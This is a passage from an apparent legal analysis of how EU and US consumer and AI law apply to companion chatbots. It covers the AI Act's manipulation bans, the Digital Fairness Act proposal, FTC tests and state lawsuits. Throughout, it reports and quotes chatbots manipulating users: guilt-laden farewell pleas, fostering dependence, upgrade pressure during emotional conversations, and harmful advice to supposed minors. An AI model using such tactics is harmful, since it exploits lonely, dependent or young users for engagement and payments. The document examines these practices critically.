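A lonely older person may also qualify under Article 5(1)(b) because of their age. The Commission writes in paragraph 117 that the isolation many older people experience can be exploited to make manipulation more effective.

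| User | Does Article 5(1)(b) cover the vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| A 15-year-old attached to a companion character | Yes, if the attachment reflects her age |
| A woman of 40 with long-term depression | Probably, as a disability, if the depression makes her easier to influence |
| A widower of 82 with memory problems and few visitors | Yes, because of his age; his isolation can make the exploitation worse |
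| A man who has lost his job and is deep in debt | Possibly, if the app makes use of his financial situation |
| A healthy man of 30 who is lonely after moving to a new city | No; only Article 5(1)(a) could apply |
| A healthy woman of 35 who has become dependent on the app itself | Probably not, unless the dependence amounts to a disability; Article 5(1)(a) could apply |

The last user has what Teo and colleagues call an emergent vulnerability. Her case is hard to fit under Article 5(1)(b), which concerns characteristics a person already has. The app created her vulnerability and then exploited it, which is arguably worse than exploiting an existing one, yet her case falls under the test less favourable to her.

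When both bans seem to apply, the Commission says the dominant aspect of the practice should decide which one to use. If an app sends the same guilt-inducing messages to everyone, an authority should use Article 5(1)(a) and consider how the messages affect vulnerable users. If the app targets children or exploits their immaturity, the authority should use Article 5(1)(b).

### When harm is significant

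The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission lists several factors for deciding whether it is significant: its severity, its context and any cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and its duration and reversibility.

A system that encourages someone to harm themselves or others clearly reaches the threshold of significant harm, and one that causes only bruises or temporary discomfort clearly does not. The difficult cases for companion chatbots lie between these. Suppose a student sleeps four hours a night for a term because her companion chatbot keeps drawing her back, and she becomes anxious and fails her exams. One such night would be trivial, but the Commission says that short-term, reversible effects can be significant if they occur frequently. It also treats combined harms as more serious than each harm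 alone, and gives the example of addictive design that leads to anxiety and then insomnia.

An authority cannot establish significant harm just by adding up small effects on many people. Scale is relevant, but the Commission says that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". If twenty million users each lose a minute and a half, the harm is not significant. Nor is it significant if one user pays €8 for an extra month out of guilt, unless the payment leads to further harm.

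Harm to people other than the user also counts. If a chatbot encouraged a man like BEUC's test persona Mark to act on his wish to beat women, the harm to his partner would be relevant even if she had never used the app.

### Plausible causation and outside causes

The authority needs to show a plausible link between the technique or exploitation, the changed behaviour and the harm. It does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular suicide, since it can be enough that the harm is reasonably likely. This is a lower standard than an injured person usually has to meet in court.

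The Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures against it. It recommends that providers be open about how the system works and what it cannot do, give users suitable controls, comply with other laws and follow good industry practice. It also says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but not in whose favour, though it would make little sense for a company to benefit from keeping its own system opaque.

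Harm from outside causes does not count if the provider could not reasonably foresee or control those causes. The Commission's example is a person who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that are "not known" and happen outside their interactions with the system.

This exclusion may protect the provider of a shopping assistant better than the provider of a companion with a memory. If a user wrote every night for a month that he had lost his job and could not go on, the companion's provider would struggle to claim that it did not know about his situation. Even if no employee read the conversations, a company that uses stored conversations to personalise its replies can hardly argue that it had no means of using them to recognise danger.

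### Persuasion that stays lawful

Article 5 does not ban persuasion, including emotional persuasion. The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by openness. Persuasion is transparent, uses accurate information and leaves the other person free to decide, while manipulation is usually covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can also matter, and a company that complies with data protection and consumer law is less likely to breach Article 5.

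Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and openly offering a paid plan is ordinary selling. The Commission contrasts such practices with a system that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

BEUC claims that Replika does something similar by showing more subscription prompts when users are highly engaged emotionally. If further testing confirmed this, it would be good evidence of a manipulative technique, but the authority would still have to prove the other conditions.

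### Two companion apps in the guidelines

The Commission describes two companion apps for adults, one to illustrate psychological harm and the other to show what Article 5 does not cover.

| | The app that creates dependence (paragraph 88) | The engaging app (paragraph 134) |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions | Human-like, with "affective computing" (software that detects or simulates emotions) |
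| **Effect on users** | They become emotionally dependent, and the app encourages addiction-like behaviour | They find the app more appealing and use it more |
| **Likely harm** | Potentially significant, such as suicidal behaviour or a risk of harming others | No serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency is reasonably likely |
| **Legal position** | Banned if all the other conditions are met | Outside the bans, though other laws still apply |

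The two apps could launch with the same features, both seeming human and using emotion to hold people's attention. They differ mainly in what happens to users afterwards, so a company can't determine whether its app is prohibited just by having a lawyer review the design. It has to keep checking whether users are becoming dependent, and act if they are.

The first example appears in a passage about types of harm, and the Commission does not say that every app that makes people dependent is illegal. An authority would also have to identify the technique and show that it materially distorted behaviour.

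Many real users fall between the two examples. One might be a man who is not suicidal but has spent every evening with his companion chatbot for a year and no longer sees his friends. The second example excludes apps that are likely to cause "unhealthy attachment and dependency", so the company cannot rely on it. But that does not make the app illegal, because the authority must still show that the harm to him is significant. The evidence from test accounts described earlier would be of limited use here, since it shows what apps write and not how a year of such messages affects people.

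In paragraph 116, the Commission gives another example, this time about children. A human-like system simulates emotional responses and so fosters unhealthy attachment in children, manipulates how long they use it and distorts their understanding of real relationships. The Commission lists anxiety, dependency and damage to the child's social and emotional development as harms, which makes the authority's task easier because it does not have to show suicidal behaviour. Companies may still seek to engage children if they respect the children's autonomy and safety and do not cause significant harm, the Commission adds.

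### Narrow bans and precaution for children

In its guidelines, the Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines (paragraph 57). But it also says that a precautionary approach is "particularly warranted" for children and other vulnerable groups when there is uncertainty and a potential for significant harm (paragraph 115).

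An authority can reconcile narrow interpretation with precaution by applying them to different questions. It can interpret narrowly when deciding what the law means, for example whether loneliness is a "specific social situation", and use precaution when facts are uncertain, such as how likely a certain design is to harm 13-year-olds. Under this approach, it should not read the list of vulnerabilities broadly, but it may act to protect children before long-term studies are finished.

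The Commission does not spell this out, and the two questions cannot always be separated. Whether a child's dependence on an app counts as "significant" harm depends on what the word means and on the facts about the child. A company facing a fine of millions of euros will cite paragraph 57, and the authority will cite paragraph 115. The authority has the better argument when the users are young and the company did little to protect them. When the users are healthy adults, there is no special reason for precaution, so doubts are more likely to favour the company.

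### What the critics say

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the two bans set a high threshold and include "highly subjective elements". For example, subliminal techniques may influence a person's decisions and also how they form values and opinions, which would be difficult to measure. Companies also complain that they can't tell in advance what is banned. The Act does not specify whether a chatbot's "I'll miss you" is manipulative, and the guidelines mostly promise a case-by-case assessment.

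The guidelines' examples only partly solve this problem. They make it fairly clear that an app must not encourage self-harm or use a person's emotional dependency to push them into ruinous purchases. They help much less with a chatbot that sounds slightly needy when a user says goodbye. But a vague term may be unavoidable, because a list of banned phrases would be easy to evade with a language model that can say the same thing in many ways.

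Critics also object that much manipulation goes unpunished because it does not cause significant harm. They are correct, and the Commission acknowledges this in paragraph 134. It accepts, for instance, that dark patterns are examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques, but Article 5 bans them only where they are likely to cause significant harm. Most of the 276 dark patterns that Rauh and colleagues counted in five companion apps would therefore fall outside the ban. The Commission answers that other laws, particularly the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, cover less harmful practices. This is reasonable, but it leaves Article 5 of little use against the everyday pressure that most users encounter.

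The Commission's guidelines address a third objection, which is that the law looks for an identifiable harmful decision, while dependence develops gradually through thousands of small ones. The guidelines state that psychological harm may accumulate over time and may not be immediately apparent, and they list cumulative effects among the factors for judging whether harm is significant. Paragraph 84 adds that the timing of the harm does not matter in cases such as addiction-like behaviour, provided that the harm is reasonably likely to occur.

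Harm that builds up over time is still hard to prove, because an authority needs data on the same users over months. Without such data, it would have to infer the long-term effects from experiments that lasted 15 minutes.

### Who enforces the bans

Each EU country must designate a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products comply with the law. It can open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a parent or a consumer organisation. If a case has effects beyond one country, the authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in other EU countries, and the Commission can decide whether the system is a prohibited practice. When the same company supplies both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT, Article 75 of the Act also gives supervisory powers to the AI Office, which is part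 of the Commission.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) of the Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two amounts. A small companion chatbot company with a turnover of €20 million would face a maximum fine of €1.4 million. Such a company may worry more about an order to change the app or withdraw it from the EU market.

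Sources disagree about when enforcement became possible. The first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series gives 2 August 2025, and Paul, Weiss gives the same date for the start of penalties. But the European Commission's May 2026 review of the banned practices, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, says that the rules on enforcing them apply only from 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the provisions on fines took effect a year before the rules on how authorities conduct their cases.

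Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems and added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The recitals that explain the changes to Article 5 discuss only this material and give no reason for altering points (a) or (b).

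The amendment could still affect some companion apps. Under its recitals, the ban covers systems built to generate such material. It also covers systems for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A companion app that let users upload a photo of a former girlfriend and receive nude "selfies" of her could fall under the ban.

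The legislators added these bans because the existing ones did not cover the generation of such images. In its May 2026 review, the Commission explained that points (a) and (b) do not apply because the system does not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. For the same reason, neither point covers a companion chatbot that upsets a user or leaks her secrets without changing what she does.

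### Whether anyone has used Article 5 against a companion chatbot

The Future of Privacy Forum reported that, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5 against a companion chatbot or anything else. In May 2026, the Commission still reported a lack of practical experience. According to the Commission's dates, authorities have had full enforcement powers for only four months as of December 2026, so there has been little time for a case to reach a decision.

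The May review shows how the Commission views these products. Companions and mental-support chatbots came up repeatedly in the 547 responses to its 2025 public consultation. One member state asked whether self-help chatbots that are not medical devices should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that the most harmful of them potentially fall under points (a) and (b). It said the same of companions that manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way. It did not propose a new ban for them, but promised to monitor them closely and collect more evidence.

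## Testing a chatbot against consumer protection law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on unfair selling since 2005, covers much of the everyday pressure that Article 5 of the AI Act does not. It applies to almost anything a business does to promote, sell or supply a product to consumers, including after the sale. An authority must show that an unfair practice was likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made, but it does not have to prove significant harm. A user who pays €8 for an extra month out of guilt has lost too little for Article 5 to apply, yet that payment can be enough under the directive.

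It can rely on any of four grounds:

| Ground | What the authority must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Blacklist** (Annex I) | The practice matches an item on the list, whatever its effect | A character urges a child to buy premium features (point 28) |
| **Misleading practices** (Articles 6 and 7) | False, misleading or missing information that is likely to change a transactional decision | An app advertises its characters as qualified therapists |
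| **Aggressive practices** (Articles 8 and 9) | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to impair freedom of choice significantly and so change a transactional decision | An app tells a widow that cancelling would mean losing someone again |
| **General clause** (Article 5(2)) | Conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour materially | An app answers most attempts to cancel with guilt |

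Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect from an honest trader.

### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

An authority normally judges a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This consumer knows that a chatbot does not suffer when they log off, which supports the company's defence. However, the Court of Justice accepted in its 2024 *Compass Banca* judgment that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions. An authority can therefore argue that a chatbot's guilt trip may sway consumers even when they know it is not suffering.

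If a company directs a practice at a particular group, the authority considers the average member of that group instead of the average consumer. This rule isn't limited to a list of vulnerabilities, so when a company advertises its app to lonely people, the benchmark is effectively the average lonely person, even though the Commission excludes loneliness from Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

Article 5(3) protects vulnerable people whom the company did not target. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour of only a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The company must also have been able to foresee this. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats the listed characteristics as examples and accepts that vulnerability can depend on a person's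 situation. Like the AI Act guidelines, this guidance does not bind courts.

The test of what a trader must foresee is objective, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody thought about lonely or depressed users. Its advertising, its data on night-time use and published research on similar apps would help show what it should have expected. But it does not have to anticipate the reaction of one unusually sensitive person.

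The "clearly identifiable group" requirement may be harder to meet. Teenagers are such a group, and people with depression probably are too. But a companion chatbot with a memory can find a different weakness in each user, and a company could argue that users with unrelated weaknesses do not form a group.

### Aggressive practices and a user's misfortune

Undue influence is the form of aggressive practice most relevant to companion chatbots. It means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A companion chatbot company controls the character, its memories and the chat history, which arguably gives it power over a user who has grown attached to them.

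In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice described undue influence as active pressure that forces the consumer's will, so having power over the consumer is not enough. Selling a romantic subscription to a lonely man is therefore not aggressive in itself.

Article 9 lists factors for identifying an aggressive practice, including its timing and persistence, abusive language and disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract. Another factor, in Article 9(c), is the exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The trader must be aware of the misfortune or circumstance and use it to influence the consumer's decision about the product.

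Suppose a man whose wife, Karen, left him a week ago tries to cancel his plan, and his companion writes, "So you're walking out too, like Karen did." A separation that recent is probably serious enough to impair his judgement, and the reply plainly uses it. The company would say it was not aware of the separation because no employee had read the chat. The directive, which dates from 2005, leaves unclear whether a trader is aware of facts that only its software has stored. An authority could respond that the company built the memory so that its product would act on such facts, and that a trader could otherwise escape Article 9(c) by automating its sales talk.

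The authority may not need to win this argument, because Article 9 lists factors rather than separate conditions. If the authority cannot prove awareness, it can still point to the timing of the message and how often the app repeats it.

Point 30 of the blacklist also comes close to covering this. It prohibits a trader from telling consumers that its job or livelihood is in danger if they do not buy. A character that says it will be deleted unless the user upgrades applies the same kind of pressure, but point 30 mentions only the trader's livelihood, not a fictional character's survival, so undue influence is a safer basis for a claim.

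### The link to a transactional decision

Unless the practice is on the blacklist, the authority must connect it to a transactional decision, meaning a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product. That is easy when a companion chatbot pleads with someone who is cancelling, but hard when the app is free or the user has already paid for the year, because someone who stays another hour after a plea spends no more money.

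The Court of Justice has read "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it held that entering a shop can be a transactional decision because it is directly related to a purchase. The Commission's 2021 guidance extends the term to continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, staying in a chat is also a transactional decision.

Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, has already acted on similar reasoning. In March 2024 it fined three TikTok companies €10 million, partly because it considered that personalised recommendations put undue influence on users to spend ever more time on the platform. The case against a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay seems at least as strong. But the Italian decision does not bind authorities elsewhere, and a company could argue that "using" a product means exercising rights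 under a contract, not every minute of conversation.

For now, an authority should also look for evidence that the chatbot influenced a decision about money. It could compare renewal rates between users who received guilt-inducing replies and those who did not, or check whether people buy upgrades soon after emotional conversations. Advertising income can also support its case, because a free user who stays longer may see and click on more advertisements. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure any of these outcomes in their farewell experiments.

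### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, as announced in its *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The act would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies in every EU country without national laws to implement it. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it.

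**Continued use.** Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They see this as writing an existing interpretation into law. For companion chatbots it would still be a large practical change, because a company could no longer dispute the point:

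| What the user does | Transactional decision under the directive? | Under the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on a free or prepaid app after it pleads with her | Arguably, if a court follows the Commission's guidance | Yes |
| Keeps her subscription after the app says she will have nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Stops seeing a friend at the app's suggestion, but uses the app no more than before | No | Probably not |

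The change would also make the farewell experiments much more useful as evidence, since they measured exactly this decision. An authority would still have to show that the reply more than trivially impaired people's ability to decide, and a court might not find 82 extra seconds enough.

**Vulnerability.** EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the proposed Article 5(3) with the current one. The new version lists disability, age and credulity, and adds any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", wording the drafters took from Article 9(c). Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

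This wording would make it easier to protect a woman whose husband has just died, but it might not help a healthy man of 30 who is lonely in a new city. His loneliness would have to be grave enough to impair his judgement, a threshold that the 2021 guidance on the current directive does not set. The proposal could therefore widen the list yet protect fewer people whose loneliness is ordinary.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects to the approach as a whole. The paper argues that tiredness, money worries, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies observe these states and adapt to them. This describes companion chatbots well. A user who is an average consumer at noon may be a vulnerable one at two in the morning, and the app is well placed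 to detect the change.

**Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the directive covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. Breaching it, or any other obligation in the same chapter, would automatically count as an unfair practice.

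A subscription screen with the companion's face in the background is obviously part of a chatbot's "interface", but it is less clear whether the chatbot's words are. Conversation probably counts as a companion chatbot's interface, since users do almost everything in the app by talking to it. A company might argue, however, that "please don't go" is content, like a line in a novel. Legislators could settle the question with one sentence in the legislation.

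The proposal also includes a blacklist of ten manipulative designs, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* summarised the list from a leaked draft two days before publication. Three items might apply to companion chatbots:

- Presenting the refusal of an offer as a wrong choice. "You'd really rather save €8 than keep me?" would be a good candidate.
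- Constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made. Nomi's "Wait, please don't go!", sent once to a researcher who said he was unsubscribing, would not be constant, but the same plea at every step of the cancellation could be.
- Sending deceptive notifications that suggest someone has contacted the user. A company would say that "Emma sent you a message" is accurate, because the user knows that Emma is a chatbot. The notification becomes harder to defend if the app has written nothing until the user opens it.

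**Addictive design.** *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Under the Digital Fairness Act, services would have to let users disable features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 17 mentions autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions, according to Domínguez de Olazábal.

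An off switch would work well for some features of a companion chatbot. Linky's users had to change at least four settings to stop its suggestive notifications, and a single switch would be an obvious improvement. A switch for a character's neediness is harder to imagine, although a company could offer a setting that keeps the character's goodbyes neutral.

The larger problem is that people must decide to use the switch. Someone emotionally dependent on a companion may feel that using the switch would hurt the companion. Users who do not notice that a teaser is manipulative have no reason to look for a switch. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the approach to cookie banners, which also leave the work to the user. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers'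 experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in system.

A company might also argue that it has met its duty by offering the switch. The proposal needs to make clear that this is no defence when the feature itself is manipulative.

Industry groups dispute the need for these rules. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that the definition could equally cover books and television. Consumer law has never required a practice to make people ill, so the lack of a diagnosis matters less than ITIF suggests. The more serious problem is that compulsion is hard to tell from enthusiasm. Looking only at hours of use would catch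 well-liked products along with manipulative ones, so a regulator would also need evidence that people want to stop and struggle to.

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an association of technology companies, argued before the proposal that existing law already addresses manipulative design and addictive features, and that a new act would duplicate it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that such designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, so they will keep appearing unless the law becomes more ambitious. They can both be right about the directive, because its general wording may well cover a companion chatbot's guilt-tripping messages, but an authority has to prove unfairness afresh in each case, and few have tried. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, cites figures from the EU's consumer protection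 commissioner according to which 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns despite the existing rules.

The leaked draft contained specific provisions on AI chatbots, particularly those that simulate personal relationships, according to Punto Informatico. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* had listed chatbots that initiate intimate relationships with users among the harms the new law should tackle. For minors, the EU's proposed KIDS Act would go further and restrict designs "likely to create emotional dependencies", a phrase quoted in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026).

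Two other provisions would limit how companion apps could use what people tell them. Article 12 would prohibit advertising that uses profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation, so an app could not select advertisements for a user based on his telling it that he was depressed. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm a minor or a vulnerable consumer, but only if the trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that the person was a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not contain it. Article 12 might therefore not stop an app from showing someone dating advertisements because he had said he was lonely.

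**Subscriptions.** Companies would have to remind users before a renewal, let them cancel online in a few clicks, and get their active acceptance before turning a free trial into a paid plan. This would help users leave without first having to explain their decision to the companion.

**Fines and timing.** The Commission could investigate infringements widespread across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In coordinated cases brought by national authorities, the maximum would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A small company with a turnover of €20 million would risk a fine of up to €1.2 million without anyone having to prove significant harm, compared with €1.4 million under the AI Act. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short for a law that would require so many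 companies to redesign their interfaces.

### Deception under US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC can rely on either ground alone. Most states have similar statutes, and many of their courts follow the FTC's interpretations.

Suppose a user of a free companion app types that she is going to bed, and the app answers, "Please don't leave me. I get so scared when you're gone."

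Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC would have to show that the message was likely to mislead, that consumers who believed it were acting reasonably, and that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect what they did about the product. The message is false, because the program is not waiting in fear, and it is likely to affect what the user does next. The hardest element to prove is that a reasonable adult would believe it. The user knows she is talking to software, and the company will compare the line to dialogue in a game.

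The FTC considers a practice from the perspective of the group it is aimed at, so it may judge an app aimed at 13-year-olds differently from one aimed at adults. A child may know that a character is a computer program and still think it gets lonely.

The FTC's past cases involved more straightforward lies. In 2014 it settled with JDI Dating, a company whose dating sites sent members messages from invented people and made them pay before they could reply. In 2024 it took action against NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, for sending fake messages that appeared to come from friends and selling subscriptions to users who hoped to learn who wrote them. Those users believed a real person was interested in them. A companion chatbot that claims to be human, or a licensed therapist, is much closer to these cases than one that says it will be sad.

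### Unfairness, applied to the same plea

The unfairness test, which has been part of the FTC Act since 1994, requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It does not require a false statement.

The injury must be substantial, and the user's loss of a few minutes of sleep is trivial. The FTC may still count a small harm to many people as substantial, which an authority applying the AI Act may not do. The bigger obstacle is the type of harm. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC says that emotional impact and other subjective harm will not ordinarily be enough. It normally looks for lost money or a risk to health or safety. Evidence that repeated pleas lead to insomnia, self-harm or unwanted subscriptions would meet this test far more easily than evidence that they make people feel guilty.

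The FTC has already included psychological harm in an unfairness case. In 2022 it alleged that Epic Games had exposed children to bullying and traumatic experiences by switching on voice and text chat with strangers by default in the game *Fortnite*. Epic settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

The company will say that the harm was reasonably avoidable because she could have closed the app. This is a good answer for a healthy adult on her first evening. It weakens once she depends on the companion, especially if the dependence grew out of hundreds of conversations and she had no warning of it. The 1980 statement supports this kind of argument. It lists undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among the practices that prevent consumers from protecting themselves, and gives the example of selling fraudulent cures to people with cancer.

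**Countervailing benefits.** The company can cite research in which users report less loneliness, but the FTC would ask about the benefits of the plea itself, not of the app as a whole. Flourish, the wellness companion in the farewell audit, produced no manipulative replies. This part of the test favours the FTC unless removing the pleas would be expensive or make the companion worse for its users.

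A claim based on a single plea to a healthy adult would therefore fail at the first step. The FTC would have a plausible case if it could show that an app pleads with dependent or underage users every night and that many of them lose sleep or money as a result.

Even if the FTC wins, it generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first breach of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made refunds harder to obtain. The agency has stronger powers over subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges, and a breach can lead to civil penalties. A company would clearly risk those penalties if its app made users argue with their companion before they could cancel.

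### The "abusive" standard

US consumer finance law contains a test that describes exploitation more directly. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, a practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product. It is also abusive if a company takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
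- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using the product;
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

Under the statute, a regulator looks at what the company gained from the consumer's weak position. The regulator does not have to show substantial injury or weigh benefits against harm. Someone who cannot bring herself to cancel because her companion says it will be heartbroken may be unable to protect her own interests. If an app calls itself a caring friend and then recommends a more expensive plan, the user may have relied on it to put her interests first.

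The main difficulty is the word "unreasonable". Sellers know more about their products than their customers do, and lonely people will pay more for company than others will. A regulator would need to explain why a particular advantage is unreasonable, perhaps because the company created the dependence or used something the customer had confided.

The federal standard covers only financial products and services, so it does not apply to an ordinary companion app. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, signed in December 2025, applies similar wording to businesses in general and lets the state's attorney general enforce it. It may be the most promising consumer law in the United States for a case about a lonely adult who paid a fair price and was not clearly lied to.

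### The FTC's work on companion chatbots

In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that Luka misled people about the app's health benefits, used misleading testimonials and designed its companions to make users emotionally dependent. They also complained that the app offered paid features during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. BEUC's tester reported the same pattern a year later.

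The claims about health benefits and testimonials are conventional deception claims, and the FTC could check them against Luka's evidence. The FTC would have to assess the claim about dependence under the unfairness test, with the difficulties described above. Anyone can send the FTC such a complaint, but the agency has no duty to investigate or reply. Luka was not among the seven companies that received FTC orders in September 2025.

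In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint against Snap over My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Department of Justice. It said it had reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or about to, and that the chatbot posed risks to young users. It did not publish the complaint. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, objected that the case was based on a misreading of the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment. Companies will probably repeat the free speech argument whenever a regulator objects to what a chatbot says. A regulator has a stronger case when it objects to false advertising, a subscription process or a decision to send messages all night.

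Under Ferguson, the FTC nevertheless opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, and enforce their age limits. Their answers could include information that outside testers lack, particularly training objectives and the results of internal experiments.

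The FTC uses this power, under Section 6(b) of its statute, for studies that do not need a specific law enforcement purpose. A study can end in a public report, and the FTC may use what it learns in later cases. These studies are often slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A year without an accusation therefore does not mean that a company that received an order in 2025 has been cleared.

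### Cases by state attorneys general

States have been quicker to sue. Their laws often set a penalty for each violation, so the total can be very large when a product has millions of users. Some also increase the penalty when the victim is vulnerable. Florida's consumer protection statute, for example, allows up to $10,000 for a wilful violation and up to $15,000 if it victimises an older person or someone with a disability.

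| Case | Filed | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Utah v. Snap | June 2025 | Snap misled families about the safety of My AI and gave minors harmful advice through it |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | January 2026 | Character.AI is unsafe for minors and hooks them through addictive design |
| Florida v. OpenAI | 1 June 2026 | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides |

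These are allegations, not findings. A lawyer should check the docket before citing one of the cases, because a state can amend or settle its claims at any time.

Utah's case is the closest to traditional consumer law. The state contrasts what Snap told the public about safety with what its chatbot, My AI, did in tests. In one test, My AI advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. In another, it gave a supposed 13-year-old tips for a first sexual experience with an adult. Utah can argue that Snap's assurances were misleading without proving that a real child followed the advice. Snap may respond that the product has changed since those tests. My AI's more careful replies to BEUC's supposed minor would help Snap resist an order about its current product, but they would not show that Snap's earlier statements were true.

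Kentucky's allegations concern the app's design more than its advertising, so the case may depend largely on whether the state can show that particular features caused minors to use the app compulsively. The company's own data on how its heaviest users behave could strengthen the state's case.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when it filed an 83-page complaint, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Attorney General James Uthmeier also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the potential penalties run into billions of dollars. Deaths and shootings are substantial injuries, but relying on them means the state must deal with much of the dispute about causation that makes private injury suits difficult. A narrower claim, that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safer than it knew it to be, would depend mainly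 on the company's statements and internal records.

Stan compares these cases with the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s, and notes that the same approach has produced $375 million in verdicts against social media companies. The comparison is strongest for the states' method of combining a company's internal documents with evidence of what it told the public, and weaker for the science. By the 1990s, researchers had studied smoking and cancer for decades, whereas the best experiment on manipulative farewells observed each participant for less than half an hour.

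## Checking the specific duties written for companion chatbots

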